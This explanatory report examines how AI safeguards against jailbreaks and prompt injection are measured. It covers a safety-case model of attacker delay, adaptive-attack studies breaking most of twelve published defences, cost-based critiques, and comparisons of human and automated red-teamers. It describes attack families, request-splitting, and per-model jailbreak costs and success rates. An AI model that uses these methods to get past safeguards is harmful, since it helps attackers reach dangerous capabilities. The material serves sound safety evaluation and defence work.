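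Without safeguards, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, they take r/Q + E(r) days. The model assumes that an attacker with the same answers has the same chance of success, only later. If p_post(t) is the chance of success with the guarded assistant, then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

The expected harm per year with the guarded assistant is

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt,

where the integral covers all times from zero upwards. It averages the chance of success over how long different attackers persist. The harm without an assistant, R(none), should be the same expression with p_none in place of p_post, and the uplift is R(post) − R(none).

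However, Clymer and colleagues' printed formula for R(none) contains p_pre. This appears to be a slip, since they define p_none but never use it in an equation, and they describe the baseline as a world without the assistant. The printed formula would also make the uplift equal to the guarded assistant's risk minus the unguarded assistant's. Safeguards in this model only cause delay, so that difference could never be above zero, and no guarded assistant would ever appear to add risk.

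### One-off and recurring effort

In the invented example below, an attacker needs 200 answers and can use ten a day, so the project takes 20 days without safeguards. Persistence follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, so the share of attackers who last at least t days is e^(−t/30). Everyone who gets all 200 answers succeeds, and nobody succeeds without the assistant.

| Safeguards | Days spent on evasion | Total days | Attackers who last |
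|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 51% |
| One universal jailbreak costs a day | 1 | 21 | 50% |
| Each jailbreak costs a day and works for five days | 4 | 24 | 45% |
| One jailbreak costs a day, and the attacker needs a new account every 20 requests, at two days each | 19 | 39 | 27% |
| Each jailbreak costs a day and works for one day | 20 | 40 | 26% |
| Evasion takes 30 days, spread evenly over the requests | 30 | 50 | 19% |

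If a universal jailbreak keeps working, an attacker only has to find it once, so it takes the same time for 20 questions as for 200. In the last row, the attacker spends an extra 0.15 days on each question, which would add three days to a project with 20 questions and adds 30 days to this one, with 200. Having to spend one day on a universal jailbreak reduces the number of successful attackers by only 3%, while the extra time per question reduces it by 63%.

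This makes some large increases in the expert hours needed for a jailbreak look less impressive. UK AISI's two tests took ten minutes and seven hours, and seven hours is about one working day. If a jailbreak found in that time worked for the whole project, the 40-fold rise would reduce the share of attackers who persist from 51% to 50%. A novice working alone would need longer.

Bans and patches can force an attacker to repeat work that would otherwise be done once. The hypothetical developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours using jailbreaks it has detected, bought or seen online. The patched rows in the table are based on the assumption that each new jailbreak is as hard to find as the first. Later ones could be harder to find if the developer is running out of weaknesses to fix, or easier if the attacker is learning.

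An attacker could also avoid the recurring effort by asking all 200 questions before the first patch. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice would gain little from this, because they would spend the rest of the day on other parts of the project. Their test runs the patching process every 24 hours or after every three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first, so that testers can't use one jailbreak on the whole list.

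Even a universal jailbreak may need more work for each question. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that the four people who answered all eight questions in its public demo each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Each spent at least three of those hours on the last question. If each of the 200 answers in the example took three hours, evasion would add 75 eight-hour days and only 4% of attackers would persist that long. Practice would probably make attackers faster, but they would also lack the demo's automatic grader, which gave participants at least 40 rounds of feedback that they needed on the sixth question.

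To calculate the risk, a developer needs the whole distribution of E(r), including the times of the fastest testers, and not just the average evasion time. Suppose half the attackers find a jailbreak at once and the other half need 60 days. The average is still 30 days, but 29% of attackers last long enough instead of 19%, because half of them face no delay.

The result also depends heavily on how long attackers persist. If they persist for 120 days on average, the 30-day delay would reduce the share who persist long enough from 85% to 66%. If every attacker gave up after exactly 30 days, the same delay would stop all of them, while the one-day jailbreak would stop none. The model relies on experts' estimates of persistence, which red-teaming cannot check because paid testers have different reasons for carrying on.

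### The model's assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They accept that some are false, but argue that a developer can choose the inputs so that any error overstates the risk.

1. A novice needs at least two weeks to succeed.
2. A fixed number of attempts take place each year, spread evenly over time.
3. Attempts are independent of one another.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
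5. Attackers make the same requests as they would to an unguarded assistant, in the same order.
6. Attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

The fifth is doubtful because attackers can change what they ask. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who split a dangerous task into small, harmless-looking questions and send them separately, which makes the attack hard to detect. The safety case allows for some of this, because testers may split up requests too and their time counts towards E(r).

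But splitting questions also means the attacker has to ask more of them. If the attacker in the example replaces each question with five harmless ones and still asks ten a day, the project takes 100 days, and 4% of attackers last that long. At 50 a day it takes 20 days, the same as without safeguards. Anthropic thinks an attacker is unlikely to gain much this way, because it designed its classifiers to block such attempts.

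The order of requests matters less. Testers can start with the easiest requests, so their curves rise faster than those of an attacker who needs answers in sequence and therefore overstate the risk. But the order has little effect on the total time for an attacker who needs every answer.

Treating time as the only obstacle can make the risk estimate too low or too high. The model adds evasion time to project time, which makes the estimate too low if an attacker can look for a jailbreak while waiting for equipment to arrive. It also treats a ban as a delay, which makes the estimate too high if the provider also reports the attacker to the police and that ends the attempt. The assistant could also encourage more people to try. In the example, the safeguards reduce the number of successful attackers by 63%, but a 2.7-fold rise in attempts would cancel out that reduction.

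Money matters too, especially if a program searches for the jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak by screening many candidates cheaply and fully testing only the promising ones. Where no candidate worked, it concludes with 95% confidence that finding a universal jailbreak would cost at least $14,200. A novice in the safety case may have almost $30,000, so a price near that lower limit would not rule out an attack.

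Attackers can also switch to a different company's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that tests found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Breaking Grok in its weakest subject cost $24. This is a problem for the baseline because, if a competitor's model already gives the same answers without resistance, 51% of the attackers in the example would succeed anyway and the new assistant would add no risk. A developer could then report zero uplift while the total risk remained high.

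The safety case separately claims that testers are, on average, more capable than novice attackers. Skilled testers break the safeguards sooner, so using their times should overstate the risk. To keep the testers motivated, the developer pays large rewards, drops contractors who do much worse than the others, and excludes people with shares in the company.

However, a novice who copies a jailbreak benefits from the skill of whoever found it. Clymer and colleagues therefore let testers search the internet and buy jailbreaks, as an attacker could, but the testers may still miss methods that better experts would find and publish. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that UK AISI seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources, which include its bounty. Curves based only on bounty participants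 could therefore make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

The model also leaves out organised groups. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. If members share a jailbreak, their attempts are not independent, and only one of them has to find it. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards at all.

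Finally, the safety case includes the claim that the safeguards will stay in place, and testers' hours are not evidence for it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure, affecting roughly 50,000 people, in which a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging. An attacker among those contractors would have spent no time evading the filters. If one in ten attackers in the example had unguarded access, the share who last would rise from 19% to 22%.

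### A universal jailbreak after release

Safeguards can also fail after a careful evaluation, when many more people start attacking them. Clymer and colleagues simulated a case in which attackers begin at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. An attacker who had reached a 10% chance of success, for example, would continue from the 10% point on the curve for a model without safeguards. Expected harm per year then rises as old and new attempts progress, and levels off higher than it was before the jailbreak.

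In the published run, the risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold. Since the hypothetical developer promises to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access within one month of noticing a problem, it would act in time. But the three-month lag depends on the simulation's example parameters. It would be shorter if projects took less time or if the risk were already close to the threshold.

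The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people make an attempt, though a widely publicised one might. The developer's month to respond begins only when it notices the danger. With these figures, a jailbreak that attackers keep secret for more than two months could push the risk over the threshold before the developer finishes responding.

In 2025, Anthropic could respond to a new jailbreak by training a classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it in one or two hours, although deploying it might take days. It expected more fundamental weaknesses to take weeks or months to fix. It predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most 10 to 20% of days.

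If attackers in the example could work only on those days, a 20-day project would take 100 to 200 days. Between 0.1% and 4% of them would persist that long, assuming they are as likely to give up on a day of waiting as on a day of work. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it knew of no public universal jailbreak for the upgraded classifiers it had launched nine months earlier. However, fixing the jailbreaks it learned about privately had taken longer than it had hoped.

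A developer can withdraw a model much faster than it can fix one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government then imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the release, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests.

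The 19-day suspension was within the safety case's one-month limit, but it followed a government order rather than an estimate that risk had crossed a threshold. The jailbreak was also narrow, and Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the episode is little evidence of how quickly the company could fix a universal jailbreak.

### How developers use the evidence

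The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, gives developers a broader process with five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control access and those that keep the others effective.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with help from outside organisations.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks may appear.
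5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

Expert hours belong in the third step, alongside automated attacks and tests on fixed sets of requests. The five steps do not set how many hours are enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses which measures developers should use and what thresholds they should set for a given level of risk. It presents the safety case, which institute staff helped to write, as one possible answer. Another is to show that a model would not be dangerous even without safeguards.

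No developer appears to have published a safety case of this kind by late 2026. Anthropic's 2025 report on its safeguards comes closest, since it uses the hours from the public demo as evidence and to judge its bounty. A $26,000 reward for a jailbreak that takes 50 hours works out at $520 an hour. But Anthropic declined to put a number on the risk of catastrophe because it lacked solid real-world statistics. It instead set a qualitative goal of placing "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm.

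Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also gave its conclusion in words, describing its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The report applied this description both to the risk its models added to that from other companies' models and to the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Assessing both keeps a model from looking safe only because its competitors are unsafe.

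Both reports assume a long project that needs dozens of answers. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might instead get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone. Mowshowitz considers this a serious possibility, because an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems. In that case, only the one-off effort would matter, and patching would come too late.

Experiments could supply some of the missing numbers. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should measure how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm beyond what existing tools allow. Such studies could help estimate p_none and p_pre, the chances of success without an assistant and with an unguarded one. They would not measure how many people attempt an attack each year or how long they persist.

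## The case for testing without a budget

All three measures depend on the resources an attacker can use, and Nasr and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that testers should not limit those resources. They consider a defence to have failed if an attacker who knows its design and has ample computing power can beat it, however long that takes.

This standard comes from cryptography. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from an 1883 paper, the designer of a cipher assumes that the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the same rule to machine learning. A defence may depend on a secret only if its owner can easily replace the secret and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. A hidden instruction that users can get a chatbot to repeat would fail the second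 condition.

Cryptographers can assume a powerful attacker because good ciphers leave an enormous margin. Guessing a 128-bit key at a trillion tries per second would take about ten billion billion years, so a thousand times more hardware would not help, though a mathematical shortcut might. Nasr and colleagues contrast this with a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours. Anyone with enough money can rent such a cluster, and renting twice as many processors roughly halves the time.

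They also object to how researchers usually test defences for language models. Some use a fixed list of old attack prompts, which the defence may have been trained to block. Others run a general-purpose attack program with little computing power and don't adjust it to the defence. Either test can make a weak defence look strong. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li let an automated attacker change its approach over several rounds in 21 scenarios. The attacker succeeded 0–1% of the time when they counted only its first turn.

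Even a budget of 200 rounds can be too small. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attacks that lasted 500 rounds. The strongest defences that relied on the model's own judgement held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed, so a tester who stopped at 200 would have passed them.

### The lesson from image classifiers

The same thing had already happened in research on image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers had claimed that they could withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of them made the model's gradients useless to standard attack programs, which then failed to find images that fooled the classifier, although such images still existed. Attacks designed for these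 defences defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

One defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers considered an attack that would work across many of these random changes, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". In their strongest test, the classifier still got 32.8% of images right. Athalye and colleagues ran the dismissed attack, and accuracy fell to zero.

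They concluded that limiting an attacker to, say, a few thousand steps is not meaningful. They do not consider one classifier more robust than another just because it takes ten seconds to fool instead of one.

Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, but often not thoroughly enough. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramer, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke 13 published defences whose designers had tried to attack them adaptively.

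The two defences that survived the attacks in the 2018 study used adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from images designed to fool it. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims for either, although the better one classified only 47% of images correctly under attack. A test with a demanding attacker can therefore still separate good defences from bad ones.

### Twelve defences for language models

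Nasr and colleagues repeated the exercise with twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For each one, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work from four families:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internal parameters to work out which changes to a prompt would bring the desired reply closer.
- Reinforcement-learning attacks train a language model to write prompts by rewarding it for those that come closest to succeeding.
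- Search attacks keep a pool of promising prompts and have a language model rewrite them repeatedly.
- Human red-teamers revise their own prompts, in this case in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them:

| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
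|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | 71% for one, about 90% or more for the others |
| Secret signals that reveal an attack | 2 | Above 80% for one, 95% for the other |

These figures are not comparable across defences, because each test largely followed the procedure in the defence's original paper. In some tests, an attack succeeded if the model answered a harmful request, while in another the model only had to print a particular phrase. The "above 80%" figure is the model's accuracy on a task that the attacker substituted for the user's, and an undefended model scored about the same.

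Nasr and colleagues tested seven of the defences on the same set of prompt-injection scenarios, which allows a more uniform comparison. The table shows the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. The static attack was a single fixed template. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the AI agent completed with the defence in place.

| Defence | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
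|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard would have looked perfect if tested only on the static attack. PIGuard did make the search attack harder, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Small differences in the table mean little, since the search ran once per scenario and its results varied a lot between runs. The Protect AI row also leaves out some scenarios.

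Nasr and colleagues argue against budgets, but this attack was limited to 800 queries per scenario and rarely needed that many. The medians exclude scenarios where the attack failed, but they still imply that 50 queries would have been enough to beat each defence in the table in at least a third of scenarios. Even a tester with a small budget would have found these defences weak, provided the attack adapted to them. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that testers should use adaptive attacks, but weaker evidence that they should ignore the resources an attack uses.

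The search attack was less successful against agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. It succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have produced high success rates here too. However, most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so the attack would probably have needed several restarts instead of a longer run.

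*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) also reports breaking all eight defences it examined. But *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) found that adaptive testing of defences for web-browsing agents was still limited. The tests of one such defence used a fixed instruction aimed at the guard, and those of another included no attacks tailored to it.

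### What a yes-or-no verdict leaves out

If every system breaks eventually, a test that records only whether a system breaks will give the same result for all of them. The two systems the UK AI Security Institute compared would both fail, although many attackers willing to spend ten minutes on a jailbreak might give up before seven hours.

In reply to Nasr and colleagues, Ehghaghi and colleagues accept that weak tests overstate robustness, but say this happens because the tests don't fully account for what attacks cost. They argue that a weakness matters in practice only if an attacker can exploit it for less than the result is worth, so defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers rather than stop every attack.

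They count the computing operations each attack uses. In one comparison, they attacked a small open model from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B, and a version of it with extra safety training. The table shows the average number of operations per goal, in trillions, that an attack had used by the time it reached half the goals.

| Attack | Standard model | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 21 | 25 |
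| PAIR (a language model revises the prompt) | 31 | 45 |
| GCG (uses gradients) | Never reached half | 189 |

The safety training raised the cost of PAIR by 43%, but an attacker who wanted to save money would use the templates, whose cost rose by only 16%. GCG became more effective. Testers who measure cost therefore still need to look for the attack that best suits the target, as Nasr and colleagues recommend. Calling both models "broken" would be correct but would leave out the small improvement.

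Commercial models differ much more, and their costs vary more than a hundredfold in *AI Security Leaderboard*. However, those tests excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies, so the true costs could be lower.

Nasr and colleagues accept that a broken defence can be useful. They recommend filters as a limited part of a larger system because filters stop some unsophisticated attackers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* makes a similar concession about image classifiers. It set out to show that the original tests were inadequate, and it does not claim that the defence techniques have no merit.

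### Why today's budget may not last

The answer to Ehghaghi and colleagues is that the effort an attack takes can fall quickly after a test. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents access to more than 30 published attack algorithms and had them try to write better ones. One target was an open model from OpenAI that screens messages for harmful content. With the same computation per attack, the best existing algorithm got 48% of 40 dangerous requests past the model, and the best new one got 80% past.

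The agents also developed algorithms on unrelated models, and these worked on a version of Meta SecAlign, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues had broken. Their success rate was 100%, compared with 82% for the best existing algorithm. Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning known methods. All these attacks need access to the target's internal parameters, which limits what they show about closed models. The figures for computation per attack also exclude the work of developing the algorithms.

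Human knowledge can also reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. *AI Security Leaderboard* compares random combinations of known jailbreak techniques with combinations that experts chose from the same pool. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations (6.3%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of 500 expert ones (77%). An attacker with the experts' knowledge would therefore need to try about a twelfth as many combinations against Grok 4.5, and about a 26th as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

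A simple calculation shows how falling costs affect a defence that stays the same. Suppose an attack costs C today, its cost halves every H months, and an attacker has a budget of B. The attack becomes affordable after

t = H × log₂(C/B) months.

If C is $16,000, B is $1,000 and H is six months, this takes two years. Doubling the initial cost to $32,000 adds only six months. These numbers are invented, and real costs would not fall so smoothly. For example, publishing a working method could cut the cost to almost nothing at once.

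Developers can also improve their defences, and the UK AI Security Institute's two tests suggest that some have done so faster than attackers have improved. A measurement of the effort a jailbreak takes is therefore useful only with a date and a description of the attackers' tools, and developers need to repeat it when the defences or tools change.

### Two different questions

Nasr and colleagues ask whether a defence is sound, meaning that no attack within its stated assumptions can defeat it, whereas Ehghaghi and colleagues ask what resources an attacker needs to defeat it, which helps to show how much harm the defence prevents now. Carlini and colleagues recognised in 2019 that the purpose of a test should determine its method. They would use very different tests for a spam filter whose attackers cannot see the model and for the vision system of a self-driving car, where the aim is to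 find the worst case.

But testers can't ignore effort even when they are asking about soundness. Although one successful attack shows that a defence is unsound, a failed attack may only mean that the attacker was not good enough. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports that a filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That is impressive, but readers can't judge the result without knowing how many attacks were tried and how well they were adapted to the filter.

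Researchers who claim that a new defence solves a problem need evidence that it is sound. So does a company that wants to let an AI agent read untrusted web pages while the agent has access to customers' email or money. An attacker could practise on a private copy of the agent, then use the finished attack on thousands of customers, with very little effort per victim.

If no available defence is sound, the company can limit what the agent is able to do. Some agents, for example, plan all their actions before they read any outside material, so the material cannot add new ones. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their search experiment because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios. But such agents can do fewer kinds of task.

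Releasing a model's parameters also calls for a demanding test, since the developer cannot recall the model when attacks get easier. By contrast, a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can ban accounts and update its filters. To decide whether a new filter is worth the harmless requests it blocks, or how quickly to fix a jailbreak, the company needs to know how much work its safeguards add for the attackers it expects, not just whether unlimited effort would defeat them.

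## Whether automated attacks can stand in for people

Measuring how much work a safeguard adds for human attackers normally means recruiting people to attack it. Automated attacks are cheaper, avoid the problem of people getting bored, and can be repeated unchanged on the next model. Most success rates at a fixed number of queries come from automated attacks, while the bounties and the UK AI Security Institute's expert hours come from people. Supporters of these measures therefore disagree about whether automated results indicate what people can do.

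If an automated attack succeeds 30% of the time, people might also succeed about 30% of the time, or the attack might only rank models in the same order as people would. The ranking is enough for a developer comparing two versions of a filter, but the safety case described earlier requires the human success rate because it converts attackers' time into expected harm.

### People against single-message programs in 2024

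In an early comparison, people far outperformed automated attacks. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced red-teamers attack four defences, all protecting versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. The researchers worked mainly at Scale AI, which tests models commercially.

The red-teamers could only chat with the model. Each of 240 harmful requests went first to one person, who had up to 30 minutes. A second person started over if the first got only part of an answer, and another took over if a reviewer rejected an apparent success, so a single request could receive up to 90 minutes of work from three people. The comparison used six automated attacks on the same requests, with the default settings of a public test suite.

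| Defence | People | Best single program | Any of the six programs | Average minutes per human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 13.9 |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 17.3 |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% | 12.6 |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (earlier test) | 0% (earlier test) | 16.5 |

On the first three defences, people beat all six programs combined by 20 to 65 percentage points. But each program had to succeed with a single message, while about 92% of the human successes took more than one turn. The study therefore compares conversations with single messages as much as it compares people with programs. Li and colleagues left out one multi-turn attack, Crescendo, because its code was not yet public. Two of the programs did have an advantage over people, since they could use the model's internal parameters.

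Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison. They add that human red-teaming cost orders of magnitude more, so a test that gave both sides the same amount of money might have come out differently. Automated multi-turn attacks have since become common (*MT-JailBench* includes five), so the size of the 2024 gap is mainly of historical interest.

The rankings are more useful. The first three defences ranked in the same order against people and programs, with RR the hardest to break and DERTA the easiest, though three defences would match by chance one time in six. CYGNET did not fit the pattern, because no program had broken it but people succeeded against it more often than against RR.

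Li and colleagues conclude that automated results are not necessarily a good proxy for human ones. However, the human and automated rankings of the defences disagree only about CYGNET, which is also the only defence that people and programs did not attack under the same conditions. Its automated figures came from the paper that introduced it, which may have used a different system prompt.

The study also found that results differed by topic. Programs had more trouble than people with requests for harassment or bullying, for example, so an automated test could give a misleading picture of which topics need better safeguards.

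A separate test shows that people's success rate depends on the time allowed. Li and colleagues had red-teamers attack a model whose developers had tried to make it forget dangerous biology. The red-teamers had no technical training in biosecurity and found 30 minutes too short, so the researchers removed the limit. The red-teamers spent 240 hours on 43 questions, more than five hours per question. Their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined, but lower than people's rates against the other four defences.

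### Hundreds of people against one search

The contest that Nasr and colleagues ran in 2025 allows a closer comparison, because contestants and the automated search faced the same task, model and defence in 29 scenarios. In every scenario, at least one contestant succeeded. The search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. Of the three contestants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

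Whether people or the program did better therefore depends on which people are counted. The 100% figure pools everyone who tried a scenario, up to about 500 people. If 300 people each had a 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 95% of the time. The program's search ran only once per scenario, without a restart.

Nasr and colleagues think running the search several times independently would help considerably. If each run had a 69% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of three runs would succeed in 97% of scenarios. The gain would be smaller if most failures came from a few scenarios that were very hard for the search.

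The comparison of query counts has a similar problem. Nasr and colleagues describe people collectively as more efficient than the program, with the best participant needing as few as 50 queries. But the query budget appears to apply to each contestant separately. If so, 300 contestants with 50 queries each could send 15,000 in total, far more than the program's 800.

The two sides also had different information. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they did not know which defence they faced, or whether there was one. When the search attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after each try, which would show whether a change had helped. Contestants also put more effort into some scenarios than others, and Nasr and colleagues say the result would be more reliable if everyone had made the same number of attempts.

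Despite these differences, the comparison is good evidence that one run of a general-purpose search could roughly match a dedicated contestant in 2025. It does not show how either would compare with a professional red-teamer, because the three people who tried everything chose to do so and may not have been the most skilled.

### When a defence seems to help the attacker

The contest shows why comparing success per submission can fail to avoid the problem of group size. For each of five defences, contestants attacked the same task with and without the defence, on several models or versions of a model. The table shows how many success rates rose, stayed the same or fell when the defence was present.

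| Defence | Rose | Same | Fell | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9.3% to 23.8% |
| Protect AI | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12.8% to 32.5% |
| Spotlighting | 4 | 0 | 2 | 28.8% to 43.7% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5.3% to 12.0% |
| MELON | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1.9% to 2.4% |

The rate rose in 17 of 30 comparisons and fell in 10. PromptGuard and Protect AI are filters, which can block an attack but should not make one more likely to work. Some of the small changes could be due to chance, but the large rises probably mean that contestants sent better attacks to the defended versions.

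One likely reason is that contestants learned from the version without the defence. The task was the same, so someone who had succeeded there could send the same text to the defended version. People who had found the task too hard may also have skipped the second version, which would leave a more skilled group.

The contest rewarded short prompts, which could have strengthened this effect by giving contestants a reason to keep shortening a working attack. Suppose someone fails 19 times and then succeeds, a success rate of 5%. If they then try 20 shorter versions and half work, their rate rises to 11 in 40, or about 28%. A contestant who starts with a working attack can use nearly all their submissions to shorten it.

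A program that starts each search from scratch avoids both effects, so it is better than a free-for-all contest for measuring what a defence adds, even if it imitates contestants poorly.

OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was the hardest model to attack for both people and the program. The search had less success against it than against the three other models it attacked without a defence. Contestants also had their lowest success rates against GPT-5 Mini in all three undefended challenges that included it. At most 1.4% of their submissions against it succeeded, compared with 4.4% to 28.8% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

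### People who use automation

Many attackers write scripts to help them, so their attacks are partly manual and partly automated. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* analyses 214,271 queries that 1,674 people sent to 30 challenges on the Crucible platform between February 2024 and March 2025. Most of the challenges involved getting a model to reveal protected information or misuse a connected system.

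The overall success rates given earlier, 2% per query and 49% per challenge attempted, combine users who differed widely. The median user sent 18 queries, while the most active sent 37,698, almost 18% of all queries. About 41% of users never solved a challenge.

People who used automation on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. The first figure covers 347 user-challenge pairs. The success rate was 76.9% in the 160 pairs where the person used only automation and 63.1% in the 187 where the person combined it with manual work.

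But the study had no direct record of who had used a script, so it inferred this from behaviour. Its initial rules labelled a session automated if it contained more than 1,000 queries, or more than 40 within a minute, and manual if it contained ten or fewer. A statistical classifier trained on these labels relied most heavily on the number of queries. Language models made the final decision for sessions the classifier flagged.

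Automated sessions averaged 472.5 queries and manual ones 8.0, so the label "automated" is partly a measure of persistence. If every query had a 2% chance of success, however it was written, a session of eight queries would succeed 15% of the time and a session of 472 would almost always succeed. The difference in query counts alone could explain a larger gap in success rates than the one in the data.

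Other biases are harder to judge. People who can write a script may already be more skilled. But they have little reason to write one for an easy challenge, which would lower automation's overall success rate. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although the study recorded only one or two automated solutions for several of these.

The solve times are even less reliable. The study reports medians of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. It describes manual work as 5.2 times faster, but those medians differ by a factor of 7.7. Anyone who solved a challenge within ten queries would also normally count as a manual user, which makes manual work look quick.

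The text and the results table also give conflicting figures for individual challenges. For popcorn, the text gives a manual solve time of 167 minutes, but the table records no manual solutions. For whatistheflag4, the text gives 3.9 minutes for manual users and 25.8 minutes for automated ones, while the table gives averages of 321 hours and 0.6 hours, respectively. A few people who returned after weeks away could raise an average that much without affecting the median, but this would not explain the popcorn figures.

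Crucible is therefore weak evidence that programs outperform people, but better evidence that testers shouldn't assume human attackers type every message themselves. More than half of the people who used automation on a challenge also worked on it by hand, and a contest that banned scripts wouldn't show what they can do with them.

### An expert's choices against random ones

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, from July 2026, comes closer to isolating what expertise adds. It compares random combinations of 67 components of known jailbreaks with combinations chosen by a single experienced red-teamer. The components can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The table counts the combinations that met FAR.AI's 75% threshold in at least one of five dangerous subjects.

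| Model | Universal, random choice (of 1,000) | Universal, expert choice (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Random and expert choices have very different success rates, but both show the same models to be weak. FAR.AI also compared the average success rates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in each of the five subjects. The rank correlation between random and expert choices was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. FAR.AI concludes that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively instead of finding different ones.

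That correlation is based on only ten model-subject pairs, and some of it may come from the difference between the two models. If Grok were weaker in every subject than Gemini was in any, both methods would rank Grok's five pairs ahead of Gemini's. The correlation would then average 0.76 even if the order of subjects within each model were random.

A more basic limitation is that the expert wrote the attacks in advance, and so could not read a refusal and change the next message, which is much of what human attackers do. The expert also did not tailor the list to any one model. The test therefore compares informed and uninformed choices from the same set of static attacks, and a person in a live conversation might find weaknesses that both lists miss.

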